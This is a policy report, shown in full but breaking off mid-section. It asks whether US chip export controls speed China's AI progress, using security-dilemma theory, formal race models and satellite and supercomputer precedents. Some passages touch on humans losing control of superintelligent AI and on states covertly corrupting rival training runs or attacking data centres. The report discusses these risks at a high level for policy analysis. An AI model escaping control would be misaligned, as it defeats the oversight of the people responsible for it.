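# Does Pursuing a Lead in AI Speed Up the Rival? American Restrictions, China's Response and the Margin for Safety

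## The case for a lead and the objection to seeking one

Nearly all of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are in the United States or China, and the American companies are ahead. Since 2022 the US government has tried to keep them ahead with export controls, which require a government licence to sell or transfer listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. The controls apply mainly to the computer chips that AI runs on and the machines that make those chips. Supporters' reasons for the controls include military strength, fear of what an authoritarian state would do with very capable AI, and safety. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a highly capable AI system does what its makers intend. Working that out takes time, which a country with a close rival may not have.

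In this report, "lead" and "gap" both mean how far American AI is ahead of Chinese AI, measured in months of model capability. The safety margin is the part of the lead that the leader could use to make systems safe without falling behind. Critics worry that policies meant to enlarge the lead push China to move faster, which shrinks the margin.

### How a lead could buy time

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the case for a lead in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. If the United States and China are level, he argued, each will rationally keep pushing ahead because AI has so much economic and military value. Anyone in Washington who proposes a safety law will hear that China would jump ahead if American companies slowed down, and Amodei thinks that reply is correct. American companies can slow down together because one law can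 bind them all, but no authority has power over both countries. If the United States were two years ahead, however, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still lead by a year and a half.

A country can get ahead by going faster or by slowing its rival down, but only going faster uses up the time the lead was meant to provide. This is why Amodei puts so much weight on export controls, which he needs to work only for a while. He granted that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but called that almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to fall in 2026, 2027 or at the latest 2030. He offered the whole plan as a guess that might prove futile.

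Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model) might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. With Chinese laboratories close behind, Anthropic expects companies on both sides to release models without prudent testing, and governments to avoid regulation. It also thinks Chinese laboratories take less care. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

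Anthropic put the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, put it at two or three months, which is too short for the United States to give up six months and stay ahead. The argument therefore supports a much bigger lead than the United States had, and so supports policies to enlarge it.

### Why seeking the lead might shrink it

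The most common version of the objection is that the controls pushed Chinese customers toward Chinese chipmakers. Before the controls, Chinese AI companies bought chips from the American company Nvidia and wrote their software to run on them. Daniel Castro (2026) argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that a company cannot build a billion-dollar business on supplies that the next American rule may cut off, so Chinese firms invested in alternatives they could control. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that designs the best-known alternative, gained growing orders and protection from foreign competition, and expanded its research and production. If that is right, the controls helped Huawei roughly as a tariff helps a new industry.

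Even without restrictions, a leader that speeds up may speed up its followers too. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a leader's success shows everyone behind it which approaches are worth pursuing. The American company OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released R1, a model of the same kind. Arbel and Tokson make an exception for the most advanced chipmaking machines, where leads have lasted for decades because they depend on industrial capacity and on know-how that nobody has written down.

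Pursuing a lead can also speed up the rival through politics, because each government may see the other's precautions as threats and respond in kind. Scholars of international relations call this pattern the security dilemma.

### Four questions

Supporters and critics of the controls often talk past each other because they are answering different questions:

1. Did China accelerate?
2. Did American policy cause the acceleration?
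3. Was the acceleration larger than the delay that the policy imposed?
4. Did anyone use the remaining lead for safety?

Chinese progress alone does not show that China sped up. Castro cites better Chinese models and a growing market share for Chinese chipmakers. But AI models improved everywhere in these years, and a domestic chipmaker's share will rise when Nvidia leaves the market, whether or not its chips get better. Acceleration has to mean a faster rise than before in something specific, such as chips produced or money committed.

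Showing that a policy caused something requires an account of what would have happened without it. David Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee, notes that China came to lead in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. His point is fair, but it shows only that China can accelerate without controls, not whether controls added anything. Timing can also mislead. On 4 April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in magnets and missile guidance systems. Paul Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, treats this as a response to American chip policy. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes it to the tariffs President Trump had imposed two days earlier.

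A restriction's effect on the size of the lead depends on two quantities, imposed delay and provoked acceleration. Imposed delay is the time the rival loses because of the restriction, compared with what would have happened without it. Provoked acceleration is the extra speed the rival gains because the restriction made it try harder or work differently. If a policy imposes a delay of *d* months and the rival's extra effort wins back *a* months, the lead changes by *d* − *a*. Both terms can be well above zero at once. When the US government tightened its rules in November 2026, *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported that the change would probably slow Chinese model development and that China was pushing harder for self-reliance.

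The answer also depends on the time frame, because a company that cannot buy chips is hurt immediately, while a factory built in response may take many years to matter. Castro grants that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies onto worse technology, but he objects to them because of the competitor that emerges later. He could be right about 2035 and Amodei about 2027. Which date matters depends on how soon one expects extremely capable AI. *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, a Brookings commentary from early 2026, argues that tight chip controls make less sense if AI far beyond human ability is not near, and it judged further scaling of models less promising. That premise now looks much weaker. By September, Amodei (2026) was describing drastically faster progress since the summer, which he attributed to AI's growing role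 in building its own successors, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that companies slow down.

Export controls do not require American laboratories to use the months they gain for safety work, and Amodei himself said only "maybe". Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the government's aim as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States more time to advance its own capabilities, which is a different purpose from safety. If American companies use the whole lead to go faster, they have no safety margin, however large *d* − *a* is.

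For each of the cases that follow, this report examines whether the rival sped up, why, and by how much. Near the end, it describes what American companies and officials did with the lead.

### Why chips matter

An AI model is an enormous set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model's output is good, and inference runs the finished model for users. Both consist largely of a vast number of multiplications, and compute is the processing power they require. For more than a decade, models have grown more capable as their makers used more compute, which researchers also need to try out ideas. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that among energy, talent and compute, China meaningfully lagged only in compute.

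The processor is the chip that does the arithmetic. Most AI companies use graphics processors, or GPUs, which carry out thousands of calculations at once, and Nvidia designs the leading ones. A fast processor is wasted if data reaches it too slowly, so manufacturers place stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside it. Most leading AI chips need HBM, and China cannot yet make enough.

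Nvidia designs processors, and other companies make them in chip factories, or fabs, which build microscopic circuits on discs of silicon. TSMC in Taiwan runs the most advanced fabs, and SMIC is its main Chinese counterpart. A lithography machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto the silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. China cannot buy them, so its fabs use older deep ultraviolet machines, which make it harder to produce advanced chips in large numbers.

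A government can therefore restrict both finished chips, which reduces a rival's compute now, and the machines that make them, which reduces its ability to produce chips later. Feith thinks the machines may matter most. The rules on finished chips set technical limits, and Nvidia designed new products to fit them. The October 2022 rule restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the result to China as the H800, until a 2023 rule closed the loophole. Nvidia then offered the H20, which Amodei called unsuitable for training but good for inference.

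How much a shortage of compute constrains AI laboratories is disputed. Chatham House argues that better algorithms increasingly let laboratories work around the shortage. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which also require compute.

### Chronology, 2019 to 2026

Triolo and Feith supply most of these dates.

- May 2019: The US Commerce Department adds Huawei to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, usually refused.
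- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the technology to manufacture them.
- 2023: China starts licensing exports of raw materials including gallium and germanium. In October the United States tightens its chip controls.
- December 2024: The United States adds further controls on advanced computing and chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1. The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which extends chip licensing to much of the world.
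- April 2025: China begins licensing seven rare earths. The Trump administration requires licences for the H20.
- May to July 2025: The Trump administration stops enforcing the Diffusion Rule, then reverses course and allows H20 exports.
- October 2025: China expands its rare-earth licensing and later suspends the expansion.
- December 2025: The Trump administration gives a green light to exports of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip.
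- 31 May 2026: The Commerce Department states that Chinese companies in third countries also need licences for advanced chips.
- November 2026: A rule on remote access, meaning the renting of computing power abroad without importing the chips, takes effect on the 19th. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China.

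### Who holds which view

Supporters of the controls agree more on the policy than on the reasons for it. Amodei wants time for safety as well as an advantage over authoritarian governments. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) still paired talks with China on safety with "holding the line on export controls". His company, Anthropic, also has a commercial stake, since it competes with the Chinese laboratories that the controls hold back. Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, argues from national security and American economic strength. He draws on Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who argued in December 2025 that Huawei could not catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* replies to Triolo that China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, and that the purpose of the controls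 was to drive its companies onto inferior hardware during an AI boom.

The critics who expect the controls to backfire mostly want fewer of them rather than none. Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, would narrow the list of restricted technologies and update the thresholds regularly. Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations. Its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) accepts a ban on sales of advanced AI technology to the Chinese military. In *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (Brookings, 2025), John Villasenor argues for letting American companies sell China highly capable chips, though not the best ones, to weaken China's incentive to build its own.

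Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the most prominent critic and has the most money at stake. In May 2025 he said the controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support to accelerate" (Arab News, *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*, 2025). The month before, Nvidia had announced a $5.5 billion write-down after the H20 decision (Dyos, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, 2025). Huang may still be right about Huawei, but his word alone is weak evidence.

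Others reject the idea of a race. Arbel and Tokson see a continuing competition with no finish line, in which a temporary lead brings modest rewards, and they think talk of a race gives companies an excuse to neglect safety. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) takes a similar view, arguing that using AI across an economy matters more than inventing it first. Milton Mueller, who directs that project, is also among the critics who expect a backfire. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he argues that the United States is "building the very rival it fears". Graylin shares both views, though he concedes that some controls might gain time in a direct conflict.

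Arbel and Tokson disagree with Anthropic about what a temporary lead is worth. Anthropic thinks that being a year or two ahead around 2028 could shape the rules for AI long afterwards, while Arbel and Tokson expect rivals to catch up before the leader gains anything lasting. Both sides agree that there is no finish line, and Anthropic's paper warns that the word "race" falsely suggests one.

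## How a search for security can speed up a rival

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. No world government protects states from each other, so each builds up its power in case the others attack. Its neighbours cannot be sure what that power is for, so they build up their own. This can happen even if nobody wants a war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the dilemma more narrowly, as the problem that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe.

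One of Jervis's examples is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping, but a fleet of that size could also raid any coast and cut off anyone's trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. He thinks they were partly right, but they overlooked that German trade and colonies had been vulnerable to the British navy all along.

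He also quotes a British army memo from 1903 about a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did, and favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

### Does pressure restrain a rival or provoke it?

MIT OpenCourseWare's 2017 course note *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises two explanations of how states blunder into conflict, which Jervis contrasted in a 1976 book. In the spiral model, one state punishes another, expecting it to behave better. The target gets frightened or angry and behaves worse, so the first state decides it was too lenient and punishes harder. In the deterrence model, a state errs by making concessions. The other state takes them for weakness, demands more and doesn't believe later warnings.

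*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) explains that the security dilemma gives the spiral model its rational foundation, because states that want only security can still drive each other into competition. *Three Types of Spirals* (Van Evera) uses the word "spiral" for conflicts that feed on themselves, so a single reaction is not enough. For AI, a spiral would mean American controls leading to Chinese measures that lead to more American controls. Castro's argument about Huawei doesn't depend on such a loop. Huawei's customers are managing a business risk, and their orders add to provoked acceleration whether or not anyone in Beijing feels threatened.

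If China would have raced anyway, however, the deterrence model implies that controls provoke almost no extra effort, because China is already trying as hard as it can. The United States therefore keeps nearly all of the delay it imposes. Lifting the controls would give China chips and invite further demands without persuading it to slow down.

The MIT note lists several conditions that help decide which model fits. One is whether what the other state wants is cumulative, meaning that giving it some makes it better able to take the rest. Compute looks cumulative, since laboratories use chips to build models that they then use for research. This favours standing firm. But the note warns that standing firm is more dangerous against a state that sincerely believes its claims are legitimate, and a government that wants its companies to be able to buy commercial chips probably believes its claim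 is legitimate.

Heavy Chinese investment after a new control does not show whether the spiral model or the deterrence model is right, because both allow for it. Better evidence would be how fast Chinese effort was growing before the controls, since the push for self-sufficiency is older than they are, and how China responded when Washington loosened them. The spiral model loses support if the trend did not change when the controls arrived, and the deterrence model loses support if Beijing reduced its effort once it could buy more American chips.

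### Chips and models in Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argued that the dilemma is much worse in some conditions than in others, depending mainly on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defence does, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next step is smaller again, and the competition settles down. The second is whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone. Together, the two variables give four possible worlds.

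| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and crises reward whoever strikes first | The dilemma persists, but states may find policies that leave all of them secure |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible, usually with some warning | Doubly stable |

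AI chips belong in the top row. The same processor can train a customer-service assistant or a tool for breaking into power grids, and a finished model can often do both civilian and military work. Chip controls also make the United States safer only to the extent that they leave China with less, whereas a fort protects its owner without weakening anyone else. Jervis thought the dilemma almost insoluble where leaders believe that their own security depends on making others insecure, and export controls come close to that description.

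It is much less clear whether AI favors the attacker or the defender. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, see a strong advantage for the attacker in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Some analysts also fear that AI could find the submarines and mobile launchers that nuclear retaliation depends on. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report this fear and a reply from the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could stop even an extremely capable AI from finding these weapons.

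The pressure to pursue a lead depends on how much harm a state expects from coming second. Jervis observed that states able to survive a rival's first move have time to wait and see. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates expected near-certain catastrophe if the Soviets got there first. Both governments can be somewhat patient about AI if Arbel and Tokson are right that followers soon catch up. But if Amodei and Anthropic are right that a lead of a year or two could matter enormously, that importance gives the United States a reason to seek one and China every reason to fear and prevent it.

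Beijing's response depends on what it believes, even if that belief is mistaken. Before 1914, European governments thought attack had the advantage and planned accordingly. They learned they were wrong only after the war had begun, when trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage.

### Adding up delay and acceleration

The earlier sum, *d* − *a*, left out the leader, whose speed a policy can also change. Let *b* be the number of months by which the policy speeds the leader up. Then:

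**change in the gap = *d* − *a* + *b***

American laboratories might gain because they get chips that would have gone to China, or because fear of China leads Washington to spend more. *b* can also be negative, for example if chipmakers lose Chinese revenue that would have paid for research.

All three quantities change over time, and the delay usually comes well before any new factories. The numbers below are invented. In this example, the gap would have stayed at 8 months without the restriction, and the leader's speed does not change (*b* = 0). Delay and acceleration are running totals, in months.

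| Year after the restriction | Imposed delay (*d*) | Provoked acceleration (*a*) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 15 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 12 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 6 | 9 | 12 | 5 |

The gap widens for three years, returns to its starting point in the fifth, and in the sixth is smaller than it would have been without the restriction. Someone should therefore want this restriction if they expect the dangerous period in year 3, but not if they expect it in year 6. An observer could most easily mistake the restriction for a failure in year 4, when the gap has just shrunk by three months but is still four months wider than it would have been without it.

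The gap can also stay the same while everyone becomes less safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader would build a dangerous system in 48 months and the rival in 56. Talk of a race then brings both dates forward by a year, to 36 and 44 months. Here *a* and *b* are both 12 and *d* is zero, so the gap is still 8 months, but safety researchers have lost a quarter of their time before the first dangerous system arrives. Any policy that claims to gain time therefore has to be judged on both the gap and the time left before that first system.

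### What formal models of a race predict

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of the pressure to cut corners on safety. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's safe victory falls as the enmity between them rises, reaching 0 at maximum enmity.

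In an invented example, team A has a capability of 2.0 and team B has 1.6, each team knows the other's capability, and enmity is at its maximum. If A chose full safety, its score would be 1.0, and B could win by setting its own safety just below 0.6. A therefore cuts its safety to 0.4, which raises its score to 1.6. B cannot beat that even with no precautions, so A wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. If A's lead were 0.8 instead of 0.4, it could win with a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%.

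This is a simple version of Amodei's argument, but in the model, enmity matters as much as the lead. If the lead is 0.4 again but B thinks a safe victory for A is half as good as its own, A can choose a safety level of 0.8 without tempting B to undercut it. B would have to drop its safety below 0.4 to win, and would do no better than if it let A finish. Halving the enmity therefore lowers the risk as much as doubling the lead did.

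A policy that increases both the lead and the enmity can therefore backfire. In that milder rivalry, the chance of disaster is 20%. If a restriction widens the lead from 0.4 to 0.6 but also raises enmity to its maximum, A can maintain a safety level of only 0.6, and the chance of disaster doubles to 40%. These figures show only that the effect is possible, since nobody knows how to measure enmity between Washington and Beijing on such a scale.

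*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states that gain technical knowledge over time at uncertain rates. In each period, they either wait or deploy the technology. A state that deploys can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

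In this model, a larger lead is safer if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the one behind is too weak to win even by neglecting safety. The one behind then holds back, and the shared risk would rise if it caught up. The reverse is true of a bitter rival that is behind but still within reach of the leader. It gambles on unsafe AI because it has no other way to win, and the leader may take more risks in response, so the danger falls if the rival catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a race. Runners level with the leader have too much to lose by cheating, those far behind give up, and those slightly further back than they would like are tempted to cut the corner.

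A few months' lead over a capable and resentful China could be the worst of these positions, and it is roughly the lead that Anthropic and Graylin described in 2026. The model gives no threshold in months, so it does not show whether the 12 to 24 month lead Anthropic hoped for would be enough to make a rival stop gambling. If Chinese laboratories tested less and released faster whenever they fell further behind, that would be some evidence for the dangerous case, while greater caution or no change would be some evidence against it.

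In the model, safety research can also raise the total risk, because making a powerful technology somewhat safer can tempt states to deploy it when they would otherwise have settled for a weaker version. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the risk.

### Does a race to superintelligence defeat itself?

Besides building faster or taking more risks with its own systems, a rival could attack the leader's. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this danger follows from the reasons people give for racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this. A government that understands this will regard a rival's project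 as a threat to its survival, and may attack before the project is finished.

Katzke and Futerman see only a few ways to avoid that danger. The rival might not realise what is at stake, which contradicts the assumption that it does. The leader might keep the project secret, which is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or the rival might believe it can still win, which requires a close race. This last condition is a serious problem for the case for a lead, because a lead long enough to allow time for safety work may also convince the rival that it is losing.

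In their view, a race would be dangerous even if it did not lead to war. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control, and a race leaves less time to prevent that. Even an obedient system would give whoever commanded it more power than a democracy could check.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in something like a stag hunt, a game that Jervis also uses. Hunters who work together catch a stag, which each prefers to chasing a rabbit alone, but any of them will go after the rabbit if he doubts the others. If they are right, both governments would accept mutual restraint once they could verify it. Katzke and Futerman think verification is possible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This is the least convincing step in their argument. Hendrycks and colleagues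 describe several attempts at superintelligence already under way inside large corporations, and they want inspections partly so that nobody sabotages a data centre that is only serving customers.

The argument is also narrower than its title suggests. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, so their objection does not cover every chip control. And if AI's military benefits arrive gradually and rivals can keep up, their main premise fails, and so does the case for the race they oppose.

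### The prediction of sabotage

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects rivals to stop any bid for AI dominance, as do his co-authors, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A worried state would begin with espionage and then covertly corrupt training runs. If that failed, it could launch an overt cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. They argue that burying the data centre would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long and insiders and hackers could still get in.

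In the accounting above, successful sabotage makes *b* negative, because pulling ahead has provoked someone into slowing the leader down. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could be stabilising, since states that expect it have a reason not to try for a monopoly and may accept inspections instead.

Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful, because political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over an activity that looks harmless. But they think the risk would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The sabotage prediction would look wrong if a country pulled far ahead and a rival who could see this did nothing. The prediction of covert sabotage is harder to test because training runs often go wrong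 for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues point out would give saboteurs cover.

### Is China racing?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) describes the risks that the United States loses the race, that the race leads to war, and that humans lose control of the AI. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and think that American talk of a race could goad it into trying. They are also not convinced that Washington has been racing consistently, given how often it has relaxed its chip controls.

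If they are right about China, a threat could still make it speed up a great deal, because it has been concentrating on other uses of AI and is not yet making its maximum effort. The evidence is the weakest part of their argument, since public statements and behaviour reveal little about a secret programme. Proof that Beijing had committed to such a programme before the American controls or the race talk began would undermine their warning.

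They also doubt that Washington would use a lead to improve safety. They propose sharing safety methods with China whoever is ahead, since no country gains from its rival losing control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) objects to calling competition in AI an arms race. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that an arms race in the usual scholarly sense requires abnormal growth in military spending, above 10% a year and sometimes as high as 25%. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of the defence budget. That figure is old, and private investment has grown enormously since, but Scharre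 excludes private money because most of it does not buy weapons. He would be proved wrong if military AI budgets surged in both countries, each in response to the other.

Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma" to "arms race", but he still worries that countries may skip tests merely because they believe they are in a race. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft whose developers, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. He therefore advises governments to stop claiming that an AI arms race exists, since the claim could encourage a rival to cut corners.

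## Two earlier restrictions: satellites in 1999 and supercomputer processors in 2015

The chip controls of October 2022 are four years old. At about that age, the restriction in the invented example looked most like a failure, although it was still working. Two earlier American restrictions on China have had more time to show their effects. In 1999 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, and in 2015 it emerged that the US government had stopped Intel from supplying processors for China's fastest supercomputer.

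### Why Congress treated satellites as weapons

In 1996 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying a communications satellite built by the American company Loral. Insurers wanted an explanation before covering another launch, so engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American satellite maker, reviewed the Chinese investigation and pointed out possible causes it had missed. The Defense Department later concluded that the engineers had very likely led China to the real fault, and that they had needed a licence to do so. A rocket that launches satellites has a lot in common with a ballistic missile, so many in Congress saw this as help for China's missile programme.

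The Clinton administration had moved commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department's lighter export rules that same year. Congress moved them back to the State Department's munitions list from 15 March 1999 and took away the president's power to reverse the change. Hoffner (2020) points out in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that the violations mainly concerned the rocket, which the satellite licences had never covered.

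The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) made a whole foreign satellite subject to American control if it contained a single American part. Pentagon monitors sat in on technical meetings with foreign customers, although close allies could get exemptions. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), the State Department refused fewer than 1% of licence applications between 2003 and 2006. Companies complained mostly about delays, which could last months.

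### How much of the market the rule cost

The Air Force Research Laboratory compared the American market share before and after the change. The "before" column covers 1996 to 1998 for revenue and 1994 to 1998 for launches. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, are the large, expensive kind that most broadcasters and telephone companies bought.

| American share of | Before | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
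|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% | 79% | 65% |
| Geostationary ones only | 72% | 66% | 62% |

The revenue figures, which critics of the rule usually quoted, show the biggest fall, but they include government satellites and so also depend on public budgets. The figures for all communications satellites are high in the 1990s partly because Iridium and Globalstar, two American operators, were launching dozens of small ones. The geostationary figures are the fairest comparison and show a fall of 10 points.

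*Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues, 2008), a study for the Pentagon that used its own database, also found a 10-point fall in the American share, from 68% of the geostationary market in 1995–1999 to 58% in 2000–2006. The European share rose from 19% to 28%. The study found only weak evidence that the rule had caused these changes.

The rule's effect is hard to isolate because the whole industry slumped at the same time. The dot-com bubble burst, and Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt. Satellites had also become so much more powerful and durable that operators needed fewer of them, and two European manufacturers had entered the market aggressively in the mid-1990s, before the rule. Via Satellite (2000), a trade magazine, reported that American manufacturers won only 38% of new contracts in the first seven months of 2000. Contracts respond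 to a rule sooner than launches do, so this low share could be evidence that the rule did harm, but so few satellites are sold each year that the share varies widely. Van Atta and colleagues put it at 37% in 2005 and 75% in 2006.

The timing also weakens the critics' case. A satellite usually takes at least three years from order to launch, and the industry counts the revenue at launch. Much of the fall in 1999–2001 must therefore come from satellites ordered before the rule changed, and that period accounts for 11 of the 21 points lost in the revenue figures. Hoffner adds that many satellites in the "before" column were ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR already applied. By 2013 the American share of revenue had recovered to 69%, with the rule still in force. He concedes that the share might have been higher without the rule, but the rule clearly hadn't driven American companies out of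 the market.

Individual customers are a better test. Van Atta and colleagues found only one major buyer, Telesat of Canada, that left American manufacturers for good after 1999. Telesat had bought 15 American satellites, but it bought its next three from the European company Astrium and blamed export controls. The Space Review describes Arabsat, an Arab operator, as abandoning its traditional American supplier for fear of the rules, but Van Atta and colleagues say Arabsat had never bought an American satellite.

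The companies' estimates suggest a rough upper limit on how much of the fall in American market share the rule caused. In the Air Force survey they reported $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales for 2003 to 2006, or about $590 million a year, when the world's satellite manufacturers were earning about $10 billion a year. If every lost sale was a satellite that a foreign rival built instead, adding those sales back would raise the American share by about six points, compared with a fall of 21. The real loss could be larger, because companies don't hear from customers who never ask for a bid, or smaller, because the companies wanted to get rid of the rule and so had good reason to blame it.

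### Satellites without American parts

The best-known response came from France, where Alcatel Space began to market an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002. Customers could launch it on a cheap Chinese rocket without US approval, and the first one flew in April 2005. Hoffner recounts that the State Department found American parts in the most successful model, and that the suppliers of those parts had failed to get licences. By 2013 Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had dropped the whole range.

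The response among component makers is less well known but was probably more durable. European engineers redesigned a star tracker, a sensor that works out which way a satellite is pointing, to use French parts instead of American ones. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), a survey by the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, 128 organisations said the controls had helped create foreign competitors. Some had licensed their technology to foreign companies because they found it so hard to export.

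So there was some provoked acceleration, but the clearest examples are in Europe, and the rule was aimed at China.

### What China's space programme did

China already had a space programme. Qian Xuesen, an engineer whom the United States had deported in 1955, had helped to found it. China launched the first satellite of its BeiDou navigation system in 2000, too soon after March 1999 for the rule to have prompted it. By 2010 China was making 15 launches a year, compared with 14 for the United States. It developed its own large communications satellite, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela.

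Van Atta and colleagues concluded that if the policy was meant to keep China behind the state of the art, it had failed, and that it had probably spurred foreign governments to develop their own industries. In their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), the Departments of Defense and State also acknowledged how far China had advanced without legal access to American space technology, but they thought that selling China more would have helped it advance further. As an example of a delay the controls had imposed, they cited China's attempt to buy a complete set of working European imaging satellites, which American re-export law blocked because the satellites contained American technology.

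This evidence shows a delay of unknown length and very little Chinese acceleration traceable to the rule. *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concludes that American satellite controls in general hindered rivals without stopping them, and became less effective as the technology spread.

The departments asked Congress to give the president back his authority over satellites, partly because so much of the licensing achieved nothing. In 2011 the Pentagon reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries and approved 95.7% of them without conditions. Congress agreed in early 2013, and in 2014 most commercial satellites and their parts returned to the Commerce Department's list, which gave American companies easier access to their allies' markets. But Congress required a policy of denial for China, so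 a European satellite with one specially designed American connector still couldn't go there.

### The processors for Tianhe-2

From June 2013, Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou was the fastest machine on the TOP500 list, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. China's National University of Defense Technology had built it with 80,000 Intel processors. It scored 33.9 petaflops (quadrillion calculations per second) on the list's benchmark. The university planned to use newer Intel chips to raise the machine's theoretical peak from 55 to about 100 petaflops in 2015.

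In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence to supply them, then refused to grant one. In February 2015 it put the university and three supercomputing centres on the Entity List, saying it believed China was using the Tianhe machines for work on nuclear explosives. The refusal became public in April.

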